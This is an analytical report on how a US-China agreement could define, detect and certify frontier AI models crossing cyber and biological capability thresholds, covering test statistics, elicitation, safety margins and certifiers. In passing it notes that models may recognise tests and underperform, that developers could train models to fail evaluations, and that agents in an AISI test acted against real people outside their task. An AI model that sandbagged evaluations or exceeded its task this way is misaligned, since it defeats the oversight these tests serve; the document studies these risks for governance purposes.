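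On August 6, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached its Critical threshold for cyberattacks, and published the finding the next day. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches that threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target from a general instruction. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. A White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company had voluntarily told the administration that it planned to delay the release.

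OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on September 1 that more testing had shown the model did meet the threshold. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the public got access two days later, with additional protections. Under a treaty that required proof of a crossing, Washington would have had to notify Beijing on September 1, two days before the release. If the treaty had instead required notice once a crossing could not be ruled out, Beijing would have had almost four weeks' notice. Chinese officials could read both findings on OpenAI's website, but they would depend on a treaty to learn about models whose developers publish nothing.

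On May 22, 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 protections, a stricter set of safeguards against weapons-related misuse and theft of the model, although it had not determined that the model had crossed the threshold requiring them. One reason was an uplift trial, in which one group drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon with the model's help and another used only the internet. The group with the model scored 63 per cent on average and the other group 25 per cent, a ratio of about 2.5. Anthropic had treated a ratio of up to 2.8 as acceptable in its risk analysis. The result was below that limit, but each average had a margin of error of 13 points, and Anthropic judged it too close to rule out a crossing.

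OpenAI made a similar decision on July 17, 2025. It treated ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and operate a computer, as High in biology, though it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. Its framework now gives this kind of decision as an example of a safety margin. The Shanghai AI Laboratory used the same standard that month, reporting that it could not rule out that most of the models it had tested were in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks. So experts in both countries already use this standard of proof, although they apply it to different thresholds.

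Forecasts can come even earlier. In June 2025, OpenAI's executives expected upcoming models to reach the company's high-risk level for biology (Fortune, 2025). About a month later, the company applied that level to ChatGPT agent. Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research counts progress the company expects as well as progress it has observed. In November 2026, the company declared that threshold met mainly on the basis of future models (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*).

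### A score of 46 when the threshold is 50

Suppose two governments agree on a test of 100 laboratory problems and set the threshold at 50 correct answers. A model solves 46. If the problems are a random sample of all those the testers might have chosen, the usual formula for the standard error gives

√(0.46 × 0.54 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.05

and the 95 per cent interval is 46 ± 1.96 × 5, or from about 36 to 56. The model's true success rate could easily be on either side of 50. A model that would solve exactly half of all such problems would score 46 or lower about one time in four.

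What the government must do with this result depends entirely on the standard of proof.

| Standard in the treaty | Score out of 100 that requires a notice | Result for a score of 46 | Mistake it risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing shown | 60 or more | No notice | Silence about a model that has crossed |
| Crossing not ruled out | 41 or more | Notice | A warning about a model that has not |
| Crossing expected soon | Any score, if the forecast passes 50 | Depends on the trend | A warning about a model that never arrives |

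When a model gets from 41 to 59 answers right, a government that waits for proof sends no notice, while one that acts on doubt does. Both approaches would often be wrong near the threshold. A model with a true success rate of 55 per cent has crossed it, but would get fewer than 60 answers right about four times in five, so it would usually go unreported under a treaty that demanded proof. A model with a true rate of 45 per cent has not crossed, but would get at least 41 right about four times in five, causing a false alarm if governments acted on doubt.

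A forecasting standard needs better data than either of the other two. For example, if the developer's previous model, four months older, solved 34 problems, 12 fewer than the current one, the gain is three problems a month, and the next model would pass 50 in about six weeks. But if the testers used a fresh set of problems each time, the gain of 12 has a margin of error of about 13, so the two tests don't even establish that the newer model is better.

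Using more problems would make the score more precise, but telling a true rate of 46 per cent from 50 takes about 600 problems, which is a lot when specialists have to write each one and check the answers. A larger test also reduces only random error. The score will still be too low if the testers have not drawn out the model's full ability, and it will measure the wrong thing if the problems don't reflect the skills needed to make a weapon.

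A small test makes it harder both to show that a model has crossed the threshold and to rule a crossing out. With only 25 problems, a model would have to solve at least 18, or 72 per cent, to show a crossing, and no more than 7 to rule one out. A government that wanted to avoid sending notices would therefore benefit from weak tests if the treaty required notice only once a crossing was proven, and from strong tests if it required notice unless a crossing was ruled out. This is a good argument for the second, more cautious standard. A false alarm also does fairly little harm when a notice doesn't stop anyone from releasing a model, although a government that receives too many will stop reading them carefully.

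### The Threshold Test Ban Treaty

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed on July 3, 1974, banned underground nuclear weapon tests with yields above 150 kilotons. Neither country could measure yields exactly, and weapon designers cannot predict them precisely, so a test planned for just under the limit might exceed it by accident. The two governments recorded an understanding that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. Such breaches would still be a cause for concern, and either side could ask for consultations about them.

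This allowed for bad luck by the country testing but not for errors by the country monitoring it. American analysts estimated Soviet yields from the explosions' seismic waves, at first with a formula suited to the Nevada test site. Waves lose less strength under the Soviet site at Semipalatinsk, so the same explosion produced a stronger signal there and the formula overstated its size. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of likely violations, while many seismologists thought the tests had stayed within the limit. In 1988 each country measured an explosion at the other's test site with its own instruments. The treaty entered into force in December 1990, with a new protocol allowing on-site measurements.

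Washington and Beijing could run into both kinds of error. An allowance like the one from 1974 would deal with chance. Crossing a threshold would not itself break a notification agreement, so the allowance would have to cover a late or missing notice that resulted from an honest test scoring a model too low. Negotiators would also find it harder to define "slight." A test of 155 kilotons is slightly over a limit of 150, but no comparable unit exists for help with a pathogen. A few more correct answers might reflect a trivial improvement, or they might mean the model can now help with the one step novices had always failed.

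The seismologists' problem would return if the two countries used different tests. The American problems might be harder than the Chinese ones, and each government would then suspect the other of hiding crossings or inventing them. The 1974 treaty provided for an exchange of data on past explosions, so that each side could adjust its formula to the other's geology. AI testers could similarly run both tests on an old model that anyone can download. If it solved 30 per cent of the American problems and 45 per cent of the Chinese ones, both governments would know that equal scores do not mean equal danger. This would reveal nothing about their newest models, but they would still have to keep the problems secret, because a developer that obtained them could train a model to pass or, to avoid a notice, to fail.

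### Terms the two governments would have to share

A workable definition would probably cover a few narrow scenarios instead of "dangerous capabilities" in general. For a scenario in which a model helps someone turn a pathogen into a weapon, the two governments would have to specify what kind of person is being helped, such as a science graduate working alone, and what tools that person would have without the model. They would also have to decide whether success means growing the organism, producing a usable weapon or releasing it, and how many deaths the weapon must be able to cause.

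They would also have to specify what they are testing. A model that only answers questions may fall short of a threshold that it would cross if it could search the web, operate laboratory equipment and make repeated attempts. OpenAI's governance framework describes the top cyber tier in terms of a "tool-augmented model", but its August statement about Astra gave almost the same definition without mentioning tools. It also matters whether safeguards are active during testing, because a released model may refuse requests that it could fulfil if someone stole it and removed the refusals. A government that wants to know what a thief could do with the model would insist on testing it without safeguards.

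The parties would next need to agree on the score, the standard of proof and when the deadline starts to run. For Astra, the deadline could have run from August 6, when OpenAI's staff reached their conclusion, or from whenever the administration heard of it. Under the later starting point, a company that was slow to tell its government would delay the foreign notice without the government breaking any promise. The parties would also need a procedure for changing all these terms together.

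If they could not agree on that much, they could let each country apply its own threshold but standardise the notice. Each notice would give the wording of the threshold, the tools the model had, the model's score with the margin of error, and whether the sender had shown that the model had crossed the threshold, had failed to rule that out, or expected it to happen soon. The Chinese government might then receive a warning about a model that its own experts would have judged to be below the threshold, but it could see where the two assessments differed.

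## How long after training can a dangerous capability stay unnoticed?

A dangerous capability can go unreported for months even when everyone involved is honest. The discovery lag is the time between a model gaining a capability and its developer or government learning of it. Testers must first test the model properly, find a way to draw the capability out (called elicitation), and confirm that the result is strong enough to cross the threshold. The developer must then tell its own government, which must tell the foreign one.

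### Where the time goes

Passing the message on need not take long. In 1959 the US government set up CRITIC, a system for sending urgent intelligence to the president and other top officials. In its first year, it cut the time such reports took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one (Hastings-Woodhouse 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*). The paper proposes a similar system for reporting dangerous AI capabilities within a US government project. A message to Beijing would also need a political decision, which could take days or weeks, but there would be no technical reason for delay.

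A model's first proper test can come late for mundane reasons, even when nobody is avoiding the result. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had to pause its highest-risk cyber evaluations after agents in one test acted against real people outside their task. It reported the incident in August 2026 and could resume most testing only around October 1, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A model finished in those weeks would have had to wait for those tests or go without them. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that waiting to test until just before release is also risky, because someone could steal the model, or its developers could misuse it, while the company is still using it internally.

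Confirming a result takes longer as models outgrow the tests. The evaluator METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks the model can complete about half the time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with an error range of 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate to 8 or 20 hours. In June, METR (2026) tried Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on what the model could do. METR thought the model probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, but said a more confident answer would take more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic. By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*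 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) described the capabilities that matter for AI research as "getting harder to measure".

Better access does not always settle whether a developer has crossed a threshold. METR staff spent months investigating how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and saw confidential evidence. They wrote in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the evidence Anthropic had redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were still very uncertain. A day later, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) took the published report to mean that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for AI-accelerated research. Cotra works at METR but had not seen the redacted parts. That same week, Anthropic had told investors only that it "may imminently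 meet" the threshold. Under a treaty, the date of such a crossing would depend on whose interpretation counted.

OpenAI took almost four weeks to go from being unable to rule out that Astra had crossed the threshold to confirming that it had. But elicitation has no natural end, because someone may find a better way to use a model at any time after its release. Models may also recognise tests or underperform on them, so even a careful evaluation can produce a score that is too low.

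### How an unchanged model gets better

A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay the same after training unless someone trains it further, but what people can do with them keeps changing. People can write better instructions or build scaffolding, which is software that gives the model tools, memory or repeated attempts. They can also let the model work longer on each problem, combine it with another model, or train it a little more on a narrow subject.

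Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, made an early attempt to put such gains on one scale. They took examples from other researchers' papers and sorted them into five kinds: tools, prompting, scaffolding, ways of choosing among several answers, and better data for further training. Ten extra points on a mathematics test may mean more or less than ten on a quiz, so they converted every gain into training computation. Suppose a model trained with computation C uses a new technique to reach a score that would otherwise have required computation C′. Then

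compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C

In one experiment, a model with 6 billion parameters wrote 100 solutions to each school mathematics problem, and a second model, trained to judge solutions, picked the best. The pair outperformed a model with 175 billion parameters that had taken about 26 times as much computation to train, so the technique improved performance by more than a 26-fold increase in training computation would have. Most of the techniques in the analysis were worth more than a fivefold increase. The extra training typically used less than 1 per cent of the computation of the original run, so it would barely count towards a compute trigger, although some techniques made the model a hundred times more expensive to use.

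Those figures describe very old models. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and they called some of their estimates implausibly high. They also warned that researchers tend to publish the benchmarks on which their technique looks best. But they concluded that a model's measured score for a dangerous capability is a lower bound on what people may later get out of it, and that conclusion still holds.

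### Gains measured in 2025 and 2026

Since then, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) has directly measured what happens when a model gets more computation for each task. The study gave six OpenAI and Anthropic models far larger budgets than most evaluations allow. Each model attempted every task ten times, and in five of those attempts it learned after each answer whether the answer was right. It could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and it summarised its earlier work whenever its context window was nearly full.

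| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
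| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

The ranges around the two large gains are almost as wide as the gains themselves, so some models may have improved a great deal and others hardly at all. The gains in software are small partly because the usual budgets are already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25 per cent. In medicine, a budget 600 times the usual one made almost no difference.

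Tests with small token budgets miss the most capability in hacking. McFadyen and colleagues also used results from ten models on 71 hacking exercises, and all ten were still improving when the testers stopped at 50 million tokens. AISI also estimates a time horizon for such exercises, but requires success 80 per cent of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifted the horizon of the best models from about 2 hours to about 14. AISI notes elsewhere that the longest exercise in that set takes a person 12 hours, so the higher figure is an extrapolation. AISI observed the effect of budget directly in a test on a simulated company network, where the models attempted a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model AISI tested could complete it with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would have concluded that none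 could do it.

AISI's explanation is that extra computation helps most when a model can check its own work. A hacker finds out within seconds whether an exploit works, while someone growing a pathogen may wait days to learn whether a culture has survived. Extra computation is therefore less likely to reveal a hidden biological ability than a hidden hacking one, though this is a guess based on medical questions and hacking exercises. None of these studies tested help with pathogens, and further training or laboratory tools might reveal more.

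Sophisticated scaffolding can also add little. In February, METR (2026) compared its own general-purpose scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, the coding products that Anthropic and OpenAI had built around their models. Claude Code beat METR's simple scaffold in 50.7 per cent of random resamples of the results, and Codex won in 14.5 per cent. Giving Claude Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens also barely changed its result. METR tested software work with budgets that were already large, so these findings fit the small gains on SWE-Bench Pro. They also suggest that, in some fields, a competent tester with ordinary tools can elicit most of a model's capability.

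### Released models that later did more

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that the model was about as good at hacking as its predecessor o3 and could not complete any of OpenAI's simulated network attacks unaided. About a week later, de Moor and Ziegler (2025), who work for the automated security testing company XBOW, reported stronger results in *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5's Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance*. In the company's platform, which supplies specialised tools and coordinates a team of agents, GPT-5 passed 79 per cent of an internal benchmark, compared with 55 per cent for a combination of earlier Anthropic and Google models. On real websites, the GPT-5 version broke into nearly twice as many targets in the same time.

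XBOW has an interest in showing that its platform matters. It also compared GPT-5 with older models inside the platform, not with GPT-5 working alone, so the 24-point difference does not measure what the scaffolding added. Still, a good platform revealed a large difference between GPT-5 and earlier models that OpenAI's own tests had missed. OpenAI had warned that better scaffolding could raise the results. But nobody showed that GPT-5 had crossed OpenAI's High threshold for cyberattacks. The first general-purpose model that OpenAI released with safeguards for that level was GPT-5.4, in March 2026, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026).

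Developers that test only their own models can also miss what those models can do in combination with another company's. In XBOW's earlier results, Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7 scored about 25 per cent alone, Google's Gemini 2.5 about 32 per cent, and the two combined about 40 per cent, according to a description of the company's chart in *Bluesky Thread* (Kellogg, 2025). If one of the models were Chinese and the other American, a treaty would also have to settle which government should report the combination.

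Other delays have been longer, though the findings were less dramatic. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 and published better accuracy results for it in July, in its report on ChatGPT agent. The later tests let o3 browse the web, which the first tests had not. In March 2026, AISI and the security firm Irregular published tests of models from November 2025 and earlier, using token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the models solved about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The delay for the November models was about four months.

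These cases show that later testing can change the assessment of a released model, within days or after several months. The change is sometimes large enough that it could put a model over a developer's threshold if its first score was just below it, though none of these cases is a confirmed late crossing.

### What a safety margin buys

A treaty can allow for later gains by setting a safety margin, so that the duty to notify begins at a score below the threshold. For example, a new model might score 38 on a test where the threshold is 50. If new scaffolding adds 8 points in month three and another improvement adds 7 in month seven, the model crosses the threshold with a score of 53.

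| Month | Score | Rule based on the measured score | Rule with a margin of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38 | No notice | Notice, since 38 is above 35 |
| 3 | 46 | No notice | Already sent |
| 7 | 53 | Notice | Already sent |

The margin gives the other government seven more months. A criminal group or an intelligence agency might have built the same scaffolding in month two and kept quiet about it, and could then have used the model to reach 50 before month seven. Notice under the first rule was on time only if the improvement did not exist anywhere until month seven.

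Immediate notice also produces some warnings about models that never cross the threshold, because nobody knows when training ends how much a model will gain later. Suppose every gain from 0 to 20 points is equally likely. A model that starts at 38 needs 12 more points, so its chance of crossing is 8 in 20, or 40 per cent. The immediate notice was right in the example, but on these odds it would be a false alarm 60 per cent of the time.

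The trade-off is easier to see with many models. If 160 models have first scores spread evenly between 30 and 50, with the same odds of later gains, half of them (80) will eventually cross the threshold. With a margin of m points, the expected number of false alarms is m² ÷ 5, and the expected number of crossings that go unreported until they happen is (20 − m)² ÷ 5.

| Margin | Notices when training ends | False alarms among them | Crossings reported only later |
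|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| 5 | 40 | 5 | 45 |
| 10 | 80 | 20 | 20 |
| 15 | 120 | 45 | 5 |
| 20 | 160 | 80 | 0 |

Widening the margin from 10 to 15 points catches 15 more crossings and adds 25 false alarms. Widening it from 15 to 20 catches only 5 more and adds 35 false alarms. If a late notice does k times as much harm as a false alarm, total harm is lowest at a margin of 20k ÷ (1 + k) points. A margin of 15 is therefore best for a government that considers a late notice three times as bad as a false alarm. These numbers depend on invented odds, and real negotiators would have to estimate the likely gains separately for hacking and for biology.

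Good testing reduces the margin a treaty needs. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30 per cent with 50 million. In AISI's hacking tests, each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of points, or roughly 5.4 in this example. At that rate, a model that scored 38 with 2 million tokens would pass 50 with about 9 million. AISI's average run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost around $10, so a government has little reason to allow a margin for this uncertainty when its testers can buy the tokens. The margin should cover techniques not yet invented and anything the testers cannot afford to try.

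Developers and evaluators have built margins into their judgements. In 2023, Anthropic counted a task as passed even if a model succeeded only one time in ten, as Davidson and colleagues note. When METR assessed GPT-5, it also considered whether further incremental development of similar models would be dangerous, and it later relied on that finding when it judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be a low-risk improvement. Such a judgement can cover a model's immediate successors, whereas a margin measured in points may not.

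A model's successor can be much more capable within months. GPT-5 scored 27 per cent on a hacking exercise in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 per cent in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). If the threshold had been 50 per cent, with a 15-point margin requiring notice from 35 per cent, GPT-5 would not have triggered a notice and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would have exceeded both levels. OpenAI responded by planning and testing as though every new model could reach its High level. A treaty with the same policy would require a notice for every new model.

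### Testing again

A government that chose a narrow margin could partly compensate by testing models again after release. In the example, tests every three months would find the crossing in month nine, and tests every six months would find it in month twelve. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends reports both at regular intervals and after each set increase in effective compute, a measure of training computation that also counts better algorithms. Developers already had testing rules based on effective compute in 2025. OpenAI tested after every doubling, Anthropic after a fourfold increase and Google DeepMind after a sixfold one. If algorithms alone improved sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, those rules would require tests about every five, nine and twelve months, respectively. Larger training runs would shorten the intervals.

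Such rules suit a developer that keeps training stronger models. They could easily fail to cover an old model for which someone else has written better software, so a treaty would also need to require tests at regular intervals or after important new techniques appear. Deciding which techniques should count is hard. In a 2025 call for proposals, Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, listed this as an open question, along with how to tell that such an advance had happened.

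Repeating a hacking test is fairly cheap. Running seventy tasks five times each, at AISI's average of $10 a run, would cost about $3,500. Trials in which people attempt biological work with a model's help take far more time and staff. Replacing tasks that models have already solved is also expensive. Lee calculates that METR would have to pay at least $8,000 to time a person on a single task that takes 160 working hours.

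Some older models are no longer available to test. When METR (2026) introduced a new version of its time-horizon tests in January, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some had been withdrawn from public use, some would have needed major changes to their scaffolding, and others were too weak to affect the trend. The new estimates mostly fell within the old error ranges, which is reassuring, but METR was updating its tasks, not trying to find the most that each old model could do. A treaty could require developers to keep withdrawn models available for testing, which would matter most where someone might have stolen a copy.

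### When the weights are already public

If a model runs only on its developer's computers, the developer can still respond to a late discovery by adding filters, blocking suspicious users, searching its records for past misuse or withdrawing the model. None of this works for a model whose weights anyone can download, because people will have copies that the developer cannot recall, and they can apply every new technique to them.

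A late notice about a public model can still help the receiving government defend itself. If the danger is a cyberattack, officials can warn hospitals and power companies and speed up fixes for vulnerable software. If it is a pathogen, they can ask companies that sell custom DNA to screen their customers more carefully. The government can also verify the sender's result by repeating the test on its own copy of the model. Before the notice, it might not have known which of hundreds of public models to examine, or what to try.

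The sender has to be careful about how much it explains. A full description of the new scaffolding would let Chinese or American testers reproduce the result within days, but if it leaked, a criminal could do the same. The sender could give the model's name, the type of danger and the score in the first message, and leave the method for a smaller group of specialists to discuss.

Notice of one public model is also a warning about others. A developer about to publish the weights of a similarly capable model could test it with the new technique first, but would have to act quickly. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, and it completed AISI's 32-step simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10, in results that AISI published on April 30, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). The difference is too small to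 mean much. If rivals catch up that fast, a government that learns of a capability seven months late should assume that several other models already have it. It may have lost the chance to repair its software before the first attacks, but it could still begin work on slower defences, such as vaccines and better hospital ventilation.

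## Who could certify a crossing so that a rival government believes it?

A government that receives a notice, or goes a year without one, has to decide how far to trust the people who did the testing. An agreement would need a certifier whose findings both sides accept. This could be the developer, a government institute, a private evaluator, a team from both countries or an international organisation. The choice matters most when the certifier finds that a model has not crossed the threshold.

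### Proving that a model cannot do something

A single demonstration can prove that a model has a capability. If an American company reported that its model could break into hardened servers, Chinese engineers could set up their own server and watch the model attack it. A live demonstration with a pathogen would be too dangerous, but visiting biologists could watch the model solve harmless proxy tasks. A company might exaggerate to impress investors, and a government might exaggerate to intimidate a rival, but the government being notified can ask for a demonstration.

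No demonstration can prove that a capability is absent. The claim would be that nobody could draw it out of the model, whatever prompts, tools, further training or computing budget they used, and testers can only try some of the possibilities. Suppose one in fifty of the methods open to a skilled attacker would succeed. Testers who try 60 methods at random will miss all the successful ones with a probability of

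0.98^60 ≈ 0.30

and would have to try about 150 to bring that down to 5 per cent. Real testers don't choose at random. People with similar training tend to try similar things, which makes a miss more likely, and nobody knows beforehand whether the right figure is one in fifty or one in five thousand.

METR's tests could not set an upper limit on Claude Mythos 5's capabilities, so METR relied partly on past trends and a small amount of evidence from Anthropic to judge that the model was roughly in line with earlier progress. Even an independent finding that a model has not crossed a threshold can therefore depend on evidence from its developer.

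A dishonest developer could hand over an older version of the model, or train the model to fail the kinds of problems the developer expected to be on the test. METR acknowledged after a 2025 review that its practices would not hold up against a developer who tried to game them. A digital fingerprint of the weights can show that two copies are identical, but someone still has to find out which copy the company's own staff are using.

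Possible certifiers differ in how much they can see, how well they can test, whom they answer to, and which foreign governments would believe them.

| Certifier | Access | Skill | Independence | Credibility with a rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Complete | High | None | Low, except when it admits a crossing |
| Its government's institute | Voluntary in the US and UK | High, but uneven across dangers | Separate from the company, not from the state | Low |
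| Private evaluator | Whatever the developer grants | High in software and AI research | Partial | Moderate |
| Joint team | Whatever both governments allow | Could combine both countries' experts | Each side watches the other | High |
| International body | None today | Would have to recruit from a small pool | Depends on its staff and funders | Potentially high |

### Developers and their governments

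Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 shows that a developer's assurance can be right and still fail to persuade. The company concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and agreed with the conclusion, but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the report. It agreed because of later test results and because there were no public reports that the model had automated a key field.

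METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that Anthropic had relied substantially on unpublished material, including internal test suites, some of which METR had seen through other work. Chinese officials would have seen only the published version and could reasonably have doubted a conclusion that was probably true.

In the United States, the obvious official certifier is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI have all agreed to let it evaluate advanced models. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes CAISI as the government's largest pool of expertise in testing such models, but it is not a regulator and cannot stop a release. In April the White House forced out its new director, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after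 he started. In June officials reportedly told it to stop publishing evaluations for a time. After these interventions, a foreign government might reasonably wonder who had approved a CAISI finding.

Expertise on nuclear weapons is held separately, by the National Nuclear Security Administration and the national laboratories, which have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a Top Secret setting since April 2024. Asia Society calls this split an "expertise-authority gap", in which the officials who understand the models seldom have the power to act on what they find, and those with the power seldom understand the models.

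President Trump's executive order of June 2026 begins to connect the two. Under the order, national security agencies work with CAISI on a classified benchmark for advanced cyber capabilities, which they use to decide whether a system is a "covered frontier model". The order encourages developers of such models to give the government up to 30 days of access before release. That could give Washington time to test a model and notify other governments before the model is public.

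The order has serious gaps as a basis for certification. Developers may decline to take part, as OpenAI could have declined to warn the White House about Astra in August. The process concentrates on cyberattacks, so a company whose model helps with pathogens could comply fully without anyone in government testing for that danger. Access before release also does little about a model that a company uses only internally. The benchmark is secret to avoid revealing American cyber operations, so Washington could tell Beijing that a model was covered but not what the model had done to qualify.

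Britain's AISI has no power to demand a model either, but it publishes a good deal about its methods, including how many tokens it allowed a model and where the results were still improving when it stopped testing. For a government such as Brazil's or India's, AISI would probably be the most useful second opinion available today, though Beijing would see it as an agency of a close American ally.

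### What China's evaluators can do

Chinese regulators have more legal power over developers than American regulators do. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) describes the compulsory registration and testing system Beijing has built over the past four years. Regulators designed it mainly to control the content AI systems generate and spread online, and have since extended it to labelling, companion chatbots and AI agents. A model could pass every check on forbidden political content without being tested on whether it can explain how to grow a pathogen.

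China's expertise in dangerous capabilities is more scattered. Asia Society lists the internet regulator, several ministries, the security services and the army among the bodies with a stake, and finds that Beijing still lacks an evaluator with clear authority over frontier risks. The China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of research institutions launched in 2025, is the closest counterpart to the Western institutes, but it has no known right to demand a model from a company. The Shanghai AI Laboratory tests for biological and cyber risks, but it also trains models, so it would sometimes be certifying its own.

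Outsiders can check Chinese models more easily than American ones because several leading Chinese developers publish their weights. CAISI tested DeepSeek's models in 2025 without asking Beijing for anything. Asia Society notes, however, that American assessments of Chinese models are sometimes politicised. Chinese testers can't do the same with Claude or GPT. In 2026 the Commerce Department used export rules to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5, for fear that adversaries would get round its safeguards. If China reports that an open-weight model has not crossed a threshold, Washington can therefore test the claim itself, while Beijing has to take a similar American finding largely on trust.

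Sheehan still thinks talks can help. If Chinese officials say they take a risk very seriously and are testing for it, the Americans cannot just believe them, but they can often tell from a few hours of technical discussion whether the other side has thought seriously about the problem. He expects this to build confidence in the other side's understanding, not in its intentions. That seems right, and it would make a certificate from a national institute somewhat more credible. But a competent tester can still lie, so such talks are better for ruling out incompetence than for ruling out concealment.

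### METR at Anthropic

A private evaluator is less closely tied to the state. METR does not take payment from Anthropic for its assessments, and it announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so money is unlikely to be its main constraint. But it sees only what a developer agrees to show it, and the terms vary widely between assessments.

METR (2026) based its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 mainly on information that Anthropic supplied. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) relied more on its own testing but said it was not trying to verify compliance with any threshold. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report.

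| METR's work in 2026 | What it could see | Anthropic's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one interview and ten business days with the model | Could review and edit the summary |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September | Ten business days with the model, on five tasks, among other evidence | Could review and edit the summary |
| Misalignment review, October | The internal risk report | Could redact any part or veto publication |
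| Research acceleration, November | Eleven weeks of internal data and interviews | Could redact anything not already public |

Anthropic did not use its veto in October. Jurkovic and colleagues made only minor changes after its comments and left their conclusions unchanged. A foreign government would still notice that the veto existed. If Anthropic had used it, Beijing might never have learned that a review had taken place.

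The November assessment is the best test so far of what a private certifier can do. It concerned Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research. The threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects its models' overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research, and if the increase plausibly comes from AI rather than, say, from buying more chips.

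Anthropic said in its public August risk report that AI had sped up its research by a factor of less than two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version, which METR read, was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two, and Anthropic thought that figure was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From its numbers, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public report would have been more informative if it had said "roughly two" instead of "less than two".

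The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about 15 interviews and examined data on training computation, headcount, benchmarks and employees' use of AI. Anthropic also gave them scores for models it had not released. They did not ask to try those models, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests for information.

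On November 5, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Not everyone on the team agreed, and the team would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 times or 3 times. The published part of the evidence relies on Anthropic's in-house capability index.

| Analysis of the index | Acceleration since October 2025 |
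|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95 per cent interval for the main estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

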